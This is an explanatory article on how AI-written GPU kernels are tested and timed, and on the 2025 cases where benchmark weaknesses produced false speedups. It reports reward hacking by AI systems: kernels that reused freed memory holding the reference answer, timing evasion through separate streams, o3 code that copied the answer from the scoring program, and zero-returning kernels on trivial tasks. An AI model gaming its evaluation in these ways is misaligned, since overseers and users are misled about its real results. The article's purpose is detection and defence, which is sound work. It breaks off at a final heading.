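# Checking the Correctness of AI-Written GPU Kernels After the 2025 Benchmark Exploits

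## How a GPU kernel is tested and timed

A GPU kernel is a program that runs on a graphics processing unit (GPU) and carries out one mathematical operation, such as multiplying two matrices, or a group of operations fused into one. A GPU runs thousands of small threads at once. Whoever writes the kernel decides which thread computes which part of the answer, and when data moves between the GPU's large, slow memory and its small, fast one. Neural networks consist almost entirely of such operations, but most people who build them never write a kernel. They use PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning that calls kernels specialists have already tuned.

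Language models can now write kernels too. The large speedups reported in 2025 for several kernel-writing AI systems, including Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, came partly from weak tests. Knowing how kernels are normally tested and timed makes those weaknesses easier to understand.

### Why anyone searches for faster kernels

A kernel that does the same work in less time lowers GPU and electricity costs on every run. The size of the saving depends on how much of the program's running time the kernel accounts for. If an operation takes a share s of the total and a new kernel runs it σ times as fast, the program saves s × (1 − 1/σ) of its time. A kernel 1.235 times as fast therefore saves about 0.6% when its operation takes 3% of the total, and about 7.6% when the operation takes 40%. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026)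 profiled seven real workloads to estimate such savings. They projected savings of 1.3% to 2.5% for language models, which already spend most of their time in expertly tuned matrix and attention kernels, and 8.6% for a recommender system in which one lookup operation takes 37% of the time. Even a 2% saving is worth paying for when a firm's GPU bill is very large.

The other reason is that expert labour is scarce. Teams rarely have time to tune an operation for every input size, number format and hardware generation, according to *KernelFalcon*, the PyTorch team's description of its own kernel-writing system. FlashAttention, the kernel that made the transformer's central operation fast, came five years after the transformer itself, the architecture behind today's language models. Moving that kernel to NVIDIA's Hopper chips took two more years. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025)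 gives this history as a reason to automate the work.

An AI system searches for a kernel in a loop. The language model receives the PyTorch code for an operation and writes a candidate kernel. A harness, the code that compiles, runs, checks and times the candidate, returns a compiler error, a report of wrong output, or a running time. The model then uses this feedback to write another version. When Ouyang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 ten turns on tasks that combine several operations, the share of tasks with a correct kernel faster than PyTorch's rose from 36% to 72%. A system can also generate many independent candidates and keep the best. With 100 attempts per task, DeepSeek-V3's share on the same set rose from 4% to 37%. Other systems train the model by reinforcement learning, with the harness's score as the reward.

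In every variant the score decides which code survives. Nothing in the loop separates a faster kernel from one that only scores as faster.

### The KernelBench procedure

Most of the evidence about these systems comes from KernelBench, a Stanford benchmark of 250 tasks in three levels. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as matrix multiplications and convolutions. Level 2 has 100 sequences of three to six operations, which a good kernel can fuse to avoid writing intermediate results to slow memory and reading them back. Level 3 has 50 complete network architectures, including AlexNet and a small GPT.

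Each task is a short Python file containing a PyTorch reference implementation, whose output counts as correct, and a function that generates random inputs. One example multiplies a 256 × 131,072 matrix by a 131,072 × 256 matrix, with every entry drawn from the standard normal distribution. The language model must return a replacement for the reference that accepts the same inputs. It may write in any GPU language, and it doesn't have to replace every PyTorch operation.

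To test correctness, the harness draws five sets of random inputs, all of the same shape, and runs the reference and the candidate on each. The outputs must match on all five. Ouyang and colleagues chose random testing because no general procedure can decide whether two programs agree on every possible input, and they chose five sets because more would slow the evaluation down. To check that five was enough, they tested 100 generated kernels with five inputs and again with 100. Fifty kernels passed both tests, 19 returned wrong values on every input in both, and 31 crashed, did not compile or returned output of the wrong shape. Five sets are therefore enough to catch ordinary mistakes. The experiment provides little evidence about kernels that are correct only for one shape or one kind of random number, because the 95 additional inputs came from the same generator.

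For timing, the harness first runs the code three times to warm up, because initial runs include one-time overhead. It then times 100 runs and takes the mean. The standard deviation stayed below 3% of the mean on the authors' machine. Speedup is the baseline's time divided by the candidate's time, and the baseline is usually the reference. If the PyTorch reference takes 2 milliseconds and the candidate takes 1, the speedup is 2.

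Correctness and speed then go into one metric, fast_p, the fraction of tasks on which the candidate is correct and has a speedup above p:

fast_p = (1/N) × Σ 1[candidate i is correct and speedup i > p]

Here N is the number of tasks, and the bracket equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. If a model attempts ten tasks, gets seven right, beats PyTorch on three of those seven, and runs more than twice as fast as PyTorch on one of those three, then fast_0 is 70%, fast_1 is 30% and fast_2 is 10%. Because the metric counts tasks, a false speedup of any size adds at most one task to the total. A mean speedup is easier to distort, since a single false 300× result among 100 tasks raises it by about 3.

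When the benchmark appeared, the best single-attempt fast_1 was 12% on Level 1, 36% on Level 2 and 12% on Level 3. Models have improved a great deal since. In September 2026, Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91.1% of 56 Level 1 tasks, and independent checking confirmed speedups on 22 of them. However, these runs used different hardware and lower numerical precision than the original ones.

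### The comparison rule

A correctness test has to allow small differences between a kernel's output and the reference. Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A fast kernel nearly always changes the order, because it splits the sum among many threads. *MKEvolve* (2026) reports the largest differences between the output of correct GPU code and a reference computed on an ordinary processor. In 32-bit arithmetic (fp32), they ranged from about 0.000000004 for softmax, which turns a list of numbers into proportions that sum to 1, to about 0.001 for a convolution. In bf16, a 16-bit format, they reached 0.5 for matrix multiplication.

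The harness therefore accepts any candidate value close enough to the reference value:

|candidate − reference| ≤ atol + rtol × |reference|

The absolute tolerance, atol, is a fixed allowance for error. The relative tolerance, rtol, adds an allowance that grows with the size of the correct answer, called the reference value. If the reference value is 2.0 and both tolerances are 0.01, the total allowance is 0.01 + 0.01 × 2.0 = 0.03, so anything from 1.97 to 2.03 passes. With both tolerances at 0.0001, the allowance shrinks to 0.0003. The absolute tolerance is needed when the reference value is at or near zero, where the relative tolerance alone would allow almost no error. A kernel fails if even one output element among millions is outside its allowance.

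KernelBench's code applies the rule slightly differently. PyTorch's comparison function multiplies rtol by its second argument, as *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) explains, and the line of KernelBench code that Agarwal and colleagues quote passes the candidate's output second. The allowance therefore grows with the candidate's value rather than the reference's. The difference is negligible for outputs near the reference. In the example above, the upper limit moves from 2.03 to about 2.0303.

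Accounts of KernelBench's default tolerance conflict, mostly because they describe different versions. The original release used 0.01 for both terms. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's announcement, *KernelBench*, calls this threshold generous and says it allows for changes of precision and alternative algorithms. By September 2026 the default depended on the number format. The code that Agarwal and colleagues quote sets 0.0001 for fp32 and 0.01 for the two 16-bit formats, fp16 and bf16. Version 0.1, which the *KernelBench* dataset card dates to 21 July 2025, came between the two. Its announcement, Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*, gives no new default. Version 0.1 probably kept 0.01, since *The FM Agent* (October 2025) describes tightening KernelBench's tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001, although it does not specify which version it started from. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026)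 calls 0.0001 "the KernelBench default", which matches the later code's fp32 setting but not the original release.

A pass "at the default tolerance" therefore means little without a version and a number format, because the defaults differ by a factor of 100. Timing settings also vary. *The FM Agent* gives one warm-up run and ten timed runs as its starting point, while the original paper used three warm-up runs and 100 timed runs. Inspect Evals' *KernelBench*, a UK government implementation of version 0.1, defaults to five correctness trials and 100 timed runs.

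### Memory, queues and streams

Three facts about GPUs matter for nearly everything that went wrong in 2025.

When a program frees a block of GPU memory, PyTorch keeps the block, with the old numbers still in it, and reuses it for the next request that fits. A carefully written kernel fills its output block with zeros first or writes to every position. But a harness may run the reference and free the block that holds the right answer before it runs the candidate. If the candidate then requests an output block of the same size and writes nothing to it, it may receive that block and return the reference's answer as its own. Stanford Scaling Intelligence lists this among the common exploits it had seen by version 0.1.

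GPU work is also asynchronous. The main program runs on the computer's ordinary processor, the CPU, and when it launches a kernel, it places the work in a queue and continues without waiting for the result. A CPU timer stopped immediately after the launch therefore measures only the launch. To time the computation, the program can synchronise, which means waiting until the GPU has finished, before it reads the clock. Alternatively, it can place markers in the queue before and after the kernel, and the GPU records the time when it reaches each one. KernelBench uses these markers, which NVIDIA's programming platform, CUDA, calls events.

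Launching a kernel also takes time, and when the kernel is very short, the launch makes up most of the measured time. Dozens of the original Level 1 and Level 2 tasks finished within microseconds on an H100, a data-centre GPU, so version 0.1 enlarged them to take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. One of them, which only replaces negative numbers with zero, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

A GPU can serve several such queues, called streams. Work within one stream runs in order, while work in different streams can run at the same time. Programmers legitimately use this to copy data in one stream while computing in another. But an event marks progress only in its own stream. If the harness puts its two events in the default stream and the candidate runs its computation in another, the closing event can fire while the computation is still running. The recorded time is then too short, though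 the output may be correct by the time the harness checks it.

### Bugs, fitted kernels and exploits

A good score can mislead in three ways.

The simplest kind of failure is an unintentional bug that the test misses, which also happens with code written by people. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) describes one in vLLM, a widely used library for running language models, where a wrong memory offset corrupted the output whenever a sequence began at certain positions. The test compared only a small part of the output and missed the bug.

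Another is a kernel fitted to the test conditions. For example, a kernel might process a list in blocks of 1,024 and have no code for a leftover piece. It is always right on a list of 4,096 numbers, but it never computes the last four numbers on a list of 4,100. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* identifies this pattern as one that benchmarks miss when they test only one input shape. KernelBench deliberately permits it because Stanford Scaling Intelligence wanted cheap, specialised kernels and required correctness only at the stated shapes. The kernel's score is valid under those rules, but it is a mistake to treat it as a guarantee that the kernel is correct on other inputs.

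An exploit is code that earns a good score through a weakness in the task or the harness rather than through a faster, correct computation. The untouched memory block and the second stream are examples. KernelBench's *Evaluation*, the project's notes for users, describes a set of kernels designed to cheat the harness, which the developers now run as a test. Some reuse cached reference results, and others alter the inputs. It also warns that any speedup above 2x is highly unlikely. A speedup that large is a good reason to look closely at a kernel, but it does not prove that the kernel is an exploit. For example, several models found a kernel more than 12 times as fast as PyTorch for multiplying a matrix by a diagonal matrix. The reference builds the full diagonal matrix, which is nearly all zeros, and multiplies by it, while the models' kernels get the same answer by scaling each row.

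Code often does not show what the model was trying to do, so intent is an unreliable way to separate the three. One candidate in the experiments of Agarwal and colleagues had to apply softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers. It worked on chunks of 1,024 instead, so each row summed to 384 when it should have summed to 1. The correct values were so small that the wrong ones still fell within the tolerance, and the kernel scored a speedup of 1.741. Agarwal and colleagues took it for their best result for two days. They class it as an exploit but note that it arose with no optimisation pressure, and a programmer could make the same mistake by misreading the layout of the data. Reporting a speedup means claiming that the candidate computes what the reference computes, under stated conditions, in less time. The row sums show that this claim is false, whatever produced the code. Knowing the intent helps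 someone study what a training run is teaching a model, but it is rarely needed to judge a kernel.

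## Case reports from 2025: reference answers left within reach

### The AI CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025 Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to rewrite PyTorch operations as CUDA kernels. The company claimed speedups "as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch (quoted in the newsletter Import AI, 2025). Its technical report, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), gives a median speedup of only 1.34x across KernelBench's 250 tasks. The larger figures came from a few extreme kernels. On their project page, Lange and colleagues claim up to 381x for instance normalization, an operation that rescales the channels of an image, and up to 147x for multiplying lower triangular matrices, which contain only zeros above the diagonal.

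The system first translates a PyTorch operation into a working CUDA kernel and compares its output with the reference. It then tries to speed the kernel up over ten generations of four candidates each. The language models see up to five earlier kernels that passed the correctness test, sorted from slowest to fastest, so they can infer what made the later ones faster. An archive of successful kernels supplies examples for related tasks. If a kernel skips the computation but still passes the correctness test, it goes to the fast end of the list, where the models treat it as the example to follow, and the archive can carry it over to other tasks.

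Soon after Sakana published its kernels, users of the social network X began running them. One user tested a kernel with a claimed speedup of 150x and found it three times slower than PyTorch. This was probably the triangular matrix kernel, whose listed speedup of 147x is the closest figure on the project page. Another test ran PyTorch and the kernel in both orders, and the kernel passed only when PyTorch ran first. A kernel that computes its own answer should pass in either order. Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, concluded that the code was subtly wrong. He added that Sakana had run its benchmark twice with wildly different results, and that this alone should have made the company stop and think.

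Sakana admitted to more over the following days. In a revised copy of the report, still dated 20 February, Lange and colleagues thank the X user main_horse for helping to expose the problem and write that the system had found a "memory exploit" in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check "in a small percentage of cases". On 24 February, Halfacree's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reproduced a statement in which the company changed this to "a number of cases". Sakana also acknowledged other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, promised a revision and apologised to its readers. According to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, a summary of a Nikkei Asia report, Ha said preliminary results put the real gain nearer "the 10% to 100% level", which would be a speedup of 1.1x to 2x.

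Sakana's largest speedups fell sharply between its project page and its revised report. Instance normalization dropped from 381x on the project page to 4.13x in a chart in the revised report, where the triangular matrix kernel reaches about 4.5x at best. The median speedup is 1.34x in both documents, but that is not evidence that the remaining kernels are correct, because a median over 250 tasks hardly changes when a few very large values shrink.

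Some very large speedups remained after the revision. The 57x for multiplying by a diagonal matrix may well be genuine, because the reference does a lot of unnecessary work. The report's 112x on another task, a convolution followed by a normalization and a mean, is more doubtful. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) excluded that task from its experiments because the correct output is indistinguishable from zero at the benchmark's tolerance. A kernel that returns zeros would therefore pass, however the harness handles memory. Sakana later replaced its announcement with the abstract of a new benchmark paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which describes existing benchmarks as having "exploitable loopholes".

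### How leftover memory passes the test

The memory exploit works because PyTorch reuses GPU memory without erasing it. Suppose the task is to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in 32-bit arithmetic. The output has about 16.8 million entries of four bytes each, which take up 64 mebibytes (MiB).

1. The harness runs the reference, which writes the right answer into a 64 MiB block of GPU memory.
2. The harness saves a copy elsewhere for the comparison, or plans to recompute the answer later, and frees the block. The numbers stay in it.
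3. The candidate requests 64 MiB for its own output with torch.empty, a PyTorch function that provides memory without clearing it. It receives the block that the harness has just freed.
4. The candidate writes nothing to the block, or fills in only a part of it.
5. The harness compares the block with the right answer, and the two match.

Meanwhile the timer has measured a kernel that did almost nothing, so the speedup is enormous.

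Anyone who reads a kernel that writes nothing can see that it is wrong. The error is much harder to spot in a kernel that computes one fiftieth of the output correctly and leaves the rest alone, because it contains real code for the right operation. A programmer could write one by accident by launching too few threads. One such kernel among forty candidates is enough to mislead the search.

METR, a research organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, had reported this problem six days before Sakana's announcement, in a study of kernel-writing models called *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025). After inspecting the models' solutions by hand, the researchers removed one result that was "way too fast". They believed that torch.empty had given the candidate the memory that held the correct reference solution. They also removed 17 solutions that used CUDA streams, because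 they could not time them reliably, though some of those may have been real improvements. Lange and colleagues cite METR's work in their report and discuss its choice of tasks and use of average speedups, but they don't mention the memory problem. The developers of Kevin, a model trained to write kernels, also encountered this exploit.

### Which checks catch it

A stricter tolerance doesn't help here. Wherever the candidate wrote nothing, its output is the reference's output, so the difference is zero whether the harness allows an error of 0.01 or 0.0001. An exact match can be a warning sign in matrix multiplication, where a fast kernel's results normally differ slightly from PyTorch's because of rounding. For simpler operations, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, a correct kernel should match exactly.

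Fresh random inputs also fail to catch this exploit, though they would catch a kernel that had stored the answer to an old problem. KernelBench runs the reference again on each new set of inputs, and each run can leave the new correct answer in memory. Running a hundred trials instead of five therefore doesn't help. Changing the size of the matrices doesn't help either, because the reference's output and the candidate's change size together. This may be how the false kernels got past Sakana's own review. Lange and colleagues write that they checked their top kernels for accuracy "over a range of inputs" and looked for exploitative code.

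Running the candidate before the reference prevents it from copying the right answer, provided that the inputs are new, because that answer isn't in memory yet. A kernel that skips the computation can at most pick up the answer to an earlier problem. If the harness has already run the reference on the same inputs, for instance while warming up, the right answer may still be in memory. Reversing the order adds almost no overhead and rejects no correct kernel. The outside testers did something close to this in February 2025.

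Tam and colleagues instead keep the reference output allocated until their harness has finished the comparison. PyTorch cannot assign a block that is still in use, so the candidate has to receive different memory. This uses one extra output block, 64 MiB in the example above. They take this precaution because their study, which compares ways for AI agents to keep track of earlier attempts, has agents refine kernels over 50 rounds on each of 50 KernelBench tasks, and even a rare accident in the harness is likely to occur somewhere in that many attempts.

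Retaining the reference's final output does not protect its intermediate results, which a reference with several steps may free along the way. For example, a reference might multiply two lower triangular matrices and then set everything above the diagonal to zero. The product is already zero above the diagonal, so the second step changes nothing. If the reference frees the memory block holding that product, the candidate can reuse it for its own output, because the block is the right size and already contains the right answer.

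Filling the memory with invalid values covers this case too. Before the candidate runs, the harness writes NaN ("not a number") into the free memory. NaN fails the tolerance test against any ordinary number, so every position the kernel leaves unwritten shows up as an error, even if there is only one among 16.8 million. If several blocks are free and the harness fills only one, the candidate may receive a different one. It is safer for the harness to create the output block, fill it with NaN and pass it to the candidate, although this means changing a benchmark in which candidates allocate their own output. The check would not fail any kernel that writes its whole output, but it would rightly fail one that adds its results to memory it assumes to be zero, because that kernel would give wrong answers in ordinary use.

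Some harnesses use weaker versions of this idea. Wafer, a start-up that evaluates AI-written kernels, empties PyTorch's cache of free memory between timed runs to reduce the chance that stale data hides a fault. It also runs each kernel repeatedly and requires the outputs to be identical to the last bit. This repeat test catches a kernel that reads beyond its allocated memory, where the contents change from run to run. It can miss the Sakana exploit, because a leftover answer stays the same until something overwrites it. It can also reject a correct kernel whose threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, because the rounding then differs slightly between runs.

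Automated code inspection would have trouble catching the partial version of the exploit. Tam and colleagues reject candidates that contain no CUDA kernel, delegate the whole computation to PyTorch, tamper with the timer or modify the inputs. A kernel that correctly computes only one fiftieth of its output can follow all of these rules. A human reader can find the fault, but only by working out which thread writes to which position and whether the threads together cover the whole output.

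Independent re-timing exposed Sakana's kernel, but timing it again in the original harness would only reproduce the false speedup, because the faulty kernel does finish early. An outsider has to build a separate test, confirm that the answer is right without PyTorch running first, and only then time the kernel. Once the kernel has to compute the entire output, it no longer gains time by skipping work.

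### An answer taken from the scoring code

In its June 2025 report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, METR described a more direct way to obtain a reference answer. A model asked to make a kernel faster wrote code that got the reference answer from the scoring program and returned it as the kernel's result. According to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, METR found this kind of behaviour unusually often on RE-Bench, its set of research-engineering tasks, and especially in OpenAI's model o3.

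This case is much better evidence of reward hacking than one involving leftover memory, because the model wrote code whose purpose was to fetch the reference answer. A carelessly written kernel that leaves its output memory unwritten can receive the answer by chance, although the speedup is equally false in both cases.

Retaining the reference output stops PyTorch from reassigning its memory block, but the answer then stays in the memory of the program that runs the candidate, where code that searches for it may find it. Filling the output block with NaN doesn't prevent copying, because the candidate overwrites the NaNs with the copied answer. Fresh inputs don't prevent it either, because the scoring program computes a new reference answer each time and the candidate can copy that one.

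Running the candidate before the reference still works, because there is no answer to find yet. It is safer to run the candidate in a separate process that receives only the inputs, and to compare the outputs in another process whose memory the candidate cannot read. The candidate could still call its own copy of the PyTorch operation and return the right answer, but it would run at roughly PyTorch's speed and so show no meaningful speedup.

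Stanford Scaling Intelligence warns that new exploits, often harder to detect, appear even after developers patch the known ones. The two cases here support that warning. Tam and colleagues' protection for the output block would have stopped the simplest form of the first exploit, but alone it would not have stopped the second.

### How common the problem is

A single kernel that passes only after PyTorch has run proves that the harness has a flaw, but it doesn't show how many other scores are wrong. Sakana first wrote of "a small percentage of cases" and later of "a number of cases", without giving a count either time. The archive it released contains 30,615 kernels, of which 17,481 had passed the correctness test, and Lange and colleagues suggest using this "verified" library to train other models. Sakana's statements are consistent with 1% of the passing kernels being false, which would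 mean about 175 bad examples, or with 10%, which would mean about 1,750.

The cases that became public are also a skewed sample, because people first check results that seem impossible, such as a claimed 150x speedup. A kernel that would match PyTorch's speed if it did all its work would score about 1.5x if it computed only two thirds of the output and took the rest from the reference answer. That is almost the same as the 1.52x median that Sakana reported for its successful tasks, so nobody would have singled it out. Finding such kernels requires rerunning the whole archive, including ordinary results, in a harness that keeps reference answers out of reach.

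*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* comes closer to measuring how often hacking occurs. It analysed thousands of agent runs on GPU kernels and other algorithms, using three frontier models and five agent set-ups, and also evaluated the code on held-out tasks. A gap between the score an agent optimises and the held-out score can reveal hacking that no one would notice in a single kernel. But the held-out tasks change only the inputs and operations. If the harness still runs the reference first and frees its memory, a kernel that reads the leftover answers will pass the held-out tasks as easily as the originals.

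## Audits of the tasks: when skipping the work gives the right answer

Some tasks have trivial answers, so a kernel that does almost nothing can score a huge speedup even if the harness prevents it from accessing the reference answer. Suppose a task applies softmax to a row of 1,000 numbers and then averages the results. Softmax outputs sum to 1, so their average is always 1/1,000. The reference computes a thousand exponentials to get this average, while a kernel that writes 0.001 without reading the row gets it much faster.

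KernelBench includes, by accident, some tasks where a kernel can skip work and still give the right answer. Stanford Scaling Intelligence chained operations to make some tasks more complex, and in some of these chains one operation cancels another. Several groups have since audited the tasks, and their counts of bad ones range from three to 88. Much of the difference comes from disagreement over kernels that replace a wasteful calculation with a mathematically equal one that takes less computation.

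### Why random inputs cannot reveal the shortcut

Random testing searches for an input on which the candidate and the reference differ. For task 13 of the original Level 2, no such input exists. The reference runs a 3D transposed convolution, which spreads each input value over a neighbourhood of the output. It then averages over the channels, adds a bias, applies softmax along the channel dimension, takes the hyperbolic tangent and multiplies by a constant. The averaging step leaves only one channel, so the softmax works on a single number x:

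softmax(x) = eˣ / eˣ = 1

This holds for every finite x. The last two steps take the tanh of this 1, which is about 0.762, and multiply it by the constant. Every element of the output equals this product, whatever the input and the convolution's weights.

*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Sakana's September 2025 paper, prints a kernel for this task with a speedup of 124x. The source code contains complete loops for the convolution and the average, but it never uses their result. It writes tanh(1) times the constant to each position. Compilers normally delete calculations whose results are never used, which would explain the speed. A reviewer who only checks that the code contains the reference's operations will find the convolution and the average. The clearest clue is a comment near the end that the softmax of a single value is always 1.

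More testing does not catch a program that skips the work when skipping it gives the right answer. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, trained a model by reinforcement learning to write faster GPU code. They considered KernelBench's five random inputs too few and used 1,000. During training they also repeated the timing on a second GPU whenever a speedup exceeded 3x. Their largest speedup, 120x, still came from a program that returns zeros on a task whose answer is always zero. The program passes all 1,000 tests because its output is correct, and a second GPU would confirm the timing because the program is fast. Changing the distribution of the inputs, for example by including negative numbers, can expose a kernel that works only on positive numbers, but it cannot expose one that is correct on every input.

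### METR's filter and the repairs in version 0.1

Since the fault lies in the task, an auditor has to examine the reference. METR did so for its February 2025 study of kernel-writing models. According to Stanford Scaling Intelligence, METR's filter removed 43 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, or 17%. Its criteria included:

- outputs so close to zero, within about 0.01, that the tolerance hides the difference between a right answer and a wrong one;
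- outputs that barely change from one random seed to the next;
- outputs that are uniform along a whole axis;
- algebra that reduces to a constant, such as the average of a softmax;
- recurrent networks that carry their hidden state over from one call to the next.

The last criterion covers a different fault, in which a network keeps state between calls. Its output then depends on the number of earlier calls as well as on the input, so the harness can reject a correct kernel merely because it called the reference and the candidate a different number of times.

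Removing a task is quick, but the benchmark then tests fewer operations. In version 0.1, Stanford Scaling Intelligence repaired what it could and replaced a task only when no fix was possible. It replaced two Level 1 tasks, a cosine-similarity loss and a task that multiplies many numbers together. The product of many random numbers, most of them between -1 and 1, is almost zero, so a kernel that returned zeros would have passed. In other Level 1 tasks, it corrected loss functions that summed instead of averaging and removed scalar multiplications that pushed outputs towards zero.

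The Level 2 repairs dealt with operations that undid each other. Some tasks had a softmax after a global average, the fault in task 13. Others enlarged an image with a transposed convolution and then pooled it back down, or applied a second normalization that had no effect. The developers reordered these steps and restored missing linear layers. In Level 3, recurrent networks now take their hidden state as an input and return it. These changes make the scores more informative, but scores on the repaired tasks can no longer be compared with scores on the originals.

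The developers followed only part of METR's list. They kept redundant operations that occur in real programs or test an unusual case. They wanted every Level 2 task to produce outputs that vary with the inputs, but three tasks did not.

### The three tasks that always return zero

*KernelBench-Verified* describes a test for constant outputs. It runs each of the 250 references with three random seeds under four input distributions: the standard inputs, and the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. A task counts as constant only if the seeds give identical outputs under all four. Only problems 23, 80 and 83 of Level 2 met this condition. The standard inputs alone would have flagged more tasks, mostly deep Level 3 networks whose untrained outputs are too small to tell apart from rounding error, but rescaling the inputs cleared all of them.

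In Problem 83, the easiest case to see, every output is 0. After a convolution and a normalization, the problem takes the minimum of each value and 0, and then clamps the result to the range from 0 to 1. The minimum turns every positive value into 0, and the clamp raises every negative value to 0. The final operation, dropout, sets some values to 0 at random and rescales the others, so the zeros don't change.

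Problem 80 multiplies the input by a weight matrix, takes the maximum of each row, subtracts the row's mean and applies the GELU activation function. Taking the maximum leaves one number in each row, which is also the row's mean, so the subtraction always gives 0, and GELU(0) = 0.

In problem 23, group normalization follows a convolution, and the task then averages everything that belongs to one example. Group normalization divides the channels into groups. Within each group it subtracts the mean μ from every value and divides by a measure of spread σ. For a group of n values, the results sum to

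Σ (xᵢ − μ) / σ = (nμ − nμ) / σ = 0

The values 2, 4 and 9, for instance, have a mean of 5, and their differences from it are −3, −1 and 4, which sum to zero. If every group sums to zero, the whole example does too, so its average is zero.

The output of problem 23 depends on the weights, although KernelBench-Verified describes all three outputs as zero regardless of them. Group normalization normally ends by multiplying each channel by a learned scale and adding a learned shift. PyTorch initialises the scales to 1 and the shifts to 0, which keeps the sum at zero, but training changes these values. Suppose a group has two channels whose normalized values average 0.5 and −0.5. With scales of 1 and 3, the channel averages become 0.5 and −1.5, and the overall average is −0.5. A kernel that returns zeros for problem 23 is therefore right on every input the benchmark can generate but wrong in almost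 any trained network. A harness could catch it by randomizing the scales and shifts as well as the inputs. This would not help with problems 80 and 83, where the answer is zero for any weights.

GPT-5.5's kernels returned zeros on problems 23, 80 and 83, with reported speedups of 71x, 34x and 235x. PyTorch takes 1.54, 0.386 and 4.27 milliseconds on these problems, so GPT-5.5's kernels must have taken about 22, 11 and 18 microseconds, which is roughly the time it takes to launch a kernel and fill some memory. Problem 83 has the largest speedup because PyTorch takes the longest to compute the zeros there.

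KernelBench-Verified excludes three zero-output tasks from the 100 in Level 2 and reports a geometric mean speedup of 0.85x for GPT-5.5 on the rest. GPT-5.5's kernels beat PyTorch on 65% of the remaining tasks, but the others are slow enough to pull the mean below 1x. Including the three tasks would raise the geometric mean to about 0.98x, almost level with PyTorch. An ordinary average would rise by more than 3, because very large speedups affect it more than they affect a geometric mean, which multiplies n speedups together and takes the nth root.

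That happened to Li and colleagues, who report ordinary averages. Their results include 120x on problem 83 and 31x on problem 80. Without those two, their Level 2 average would fall from 3.55x to about 2.1x, while the median of 1.39x would hardly move. They present the 120x as a "particularly impressive" discovery, which they call a mathematical short-circuit. (Their discussion gives the task's number as 38, but their results list the speedup under 83, and the operations they say the model simplified are those of problem 83.)

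They also measured a 29x speedup from returning zeros alone. The remaining gain, up to 121x, came from preparing the zeros in advance, recognising the standard input shape and storing the convolution's settings. These additions only made it faster to return a stored answer, and they gave no speedup when the short-circuit was switched off.

### The diagonal matrix and the dispute over simplification

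Task 12 of Level 1, the multiplication by a diagonal matrix, is harder to judge. It receives a list a of N numbers and an N × M matrix B. The reference builds the full N × N diagonal matrix from a and multiplies it by B. The entry in row i and column j of the product is

Σₖ diag(a)ᵢₖ × Bₖⱼ = aᵢ × Bᵢⱼ

because diag(a)ᵢₖ is zero unless k equals i. Multiplying each row of B by one number therefore gives the same result. For N = M = 4,096, this takes 16.8 million multiplications, where a full matrix product takes 68.7 billion. The gain in time is much smaller than this factor of 4,096, because the shorter version still has to read B and write out a result of the same size. The two methods can differ only if B contains an infinity or a NaN. Zero times infinity is NaN, so in the reference one infinite entry spoils a whole column.

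Sakana's kernel for this task reached a 51x speedup. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* presents it as one of two examples of cheating, alongside the softmax kernel, on the grounds that the PyTorch baseline is inefficient. Li and colleagues present the same simplification on their first page as an example of what their model can do, with a 64x speedup on a different GPU. They argue that reinforcement learning is valuable because it can search through many equivalent ways of writing a computation.

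Both descriptions are partly right. If a firm's program contains this wasteful multiplication, the simplification saves time whether a human or a model spotted it. But the result is weak evidence of a model's ability to write GPU code. The solution that Li and colleagues print is a single line of PyTorch, `A.unsqueeze(1) * B`, with no CUDA. Stanford Scaling Intelligence lists calling PyTorch instead of writing a kernel among the common forms of reward hacking. Sakana's version is at least a real CUDA kernel. Both solutions compute what the reference computes, so "cheating" is the wrong word for either.

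*KernelBench-Verified* uses a simple test, which is whether the output depends on the input. It keeps problems 18, 42 and 44 of Level 2, although the best models use algebra to beat PyTorch on them by more than 10x. In problem 44, a transposed convolution comes before an average over all positions. A transposed convolution multiplies each input value by every weight in the filter and adds the products into the output. Apart from any edges that the task trims off, the sum of the output therefore equals the sum of the inputs times the sum of the weights. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 1 and 4, the output is 2, 11 and 12, which sums to 25, and (2 + 3) × (1 + 4) is also 25. A kernel can skip the convolution and use these two sums instead. Its output still changes with the data, so *KernelBench-Verified* counts this as real, if very small, computation.

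A program can apply this rule to every task without anyone's judgement, but the rule does not separate good kernel writing from good algebra. Noticing that a minimum and a clamp leave only zero takes much the same skill as noticing that an average makes a convolution unnecessary, yet the rule throws out the first and rewards the second.

Giving the baseline the same simplification would be fairer. Once any candidate has found that row scaling can replace the diagonal multiplication, the harness can time the one-line PyTorch version as a second baseline. Li and colleagues' solution would then score 1x, because it is that line, and Sakana's kernel would be scored on the speedup its CUDA code adds. For problem 83, the second baseline would be a PyTorch call that returns zeros, which would eliminate the 235x speedup too. Nobody would have to decide which simplifications are cheating, and the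 harness could still report the original speedup alongside the new one for anyone whose program contains the wasteful code.

### Sakana's list and the 1.49x figure

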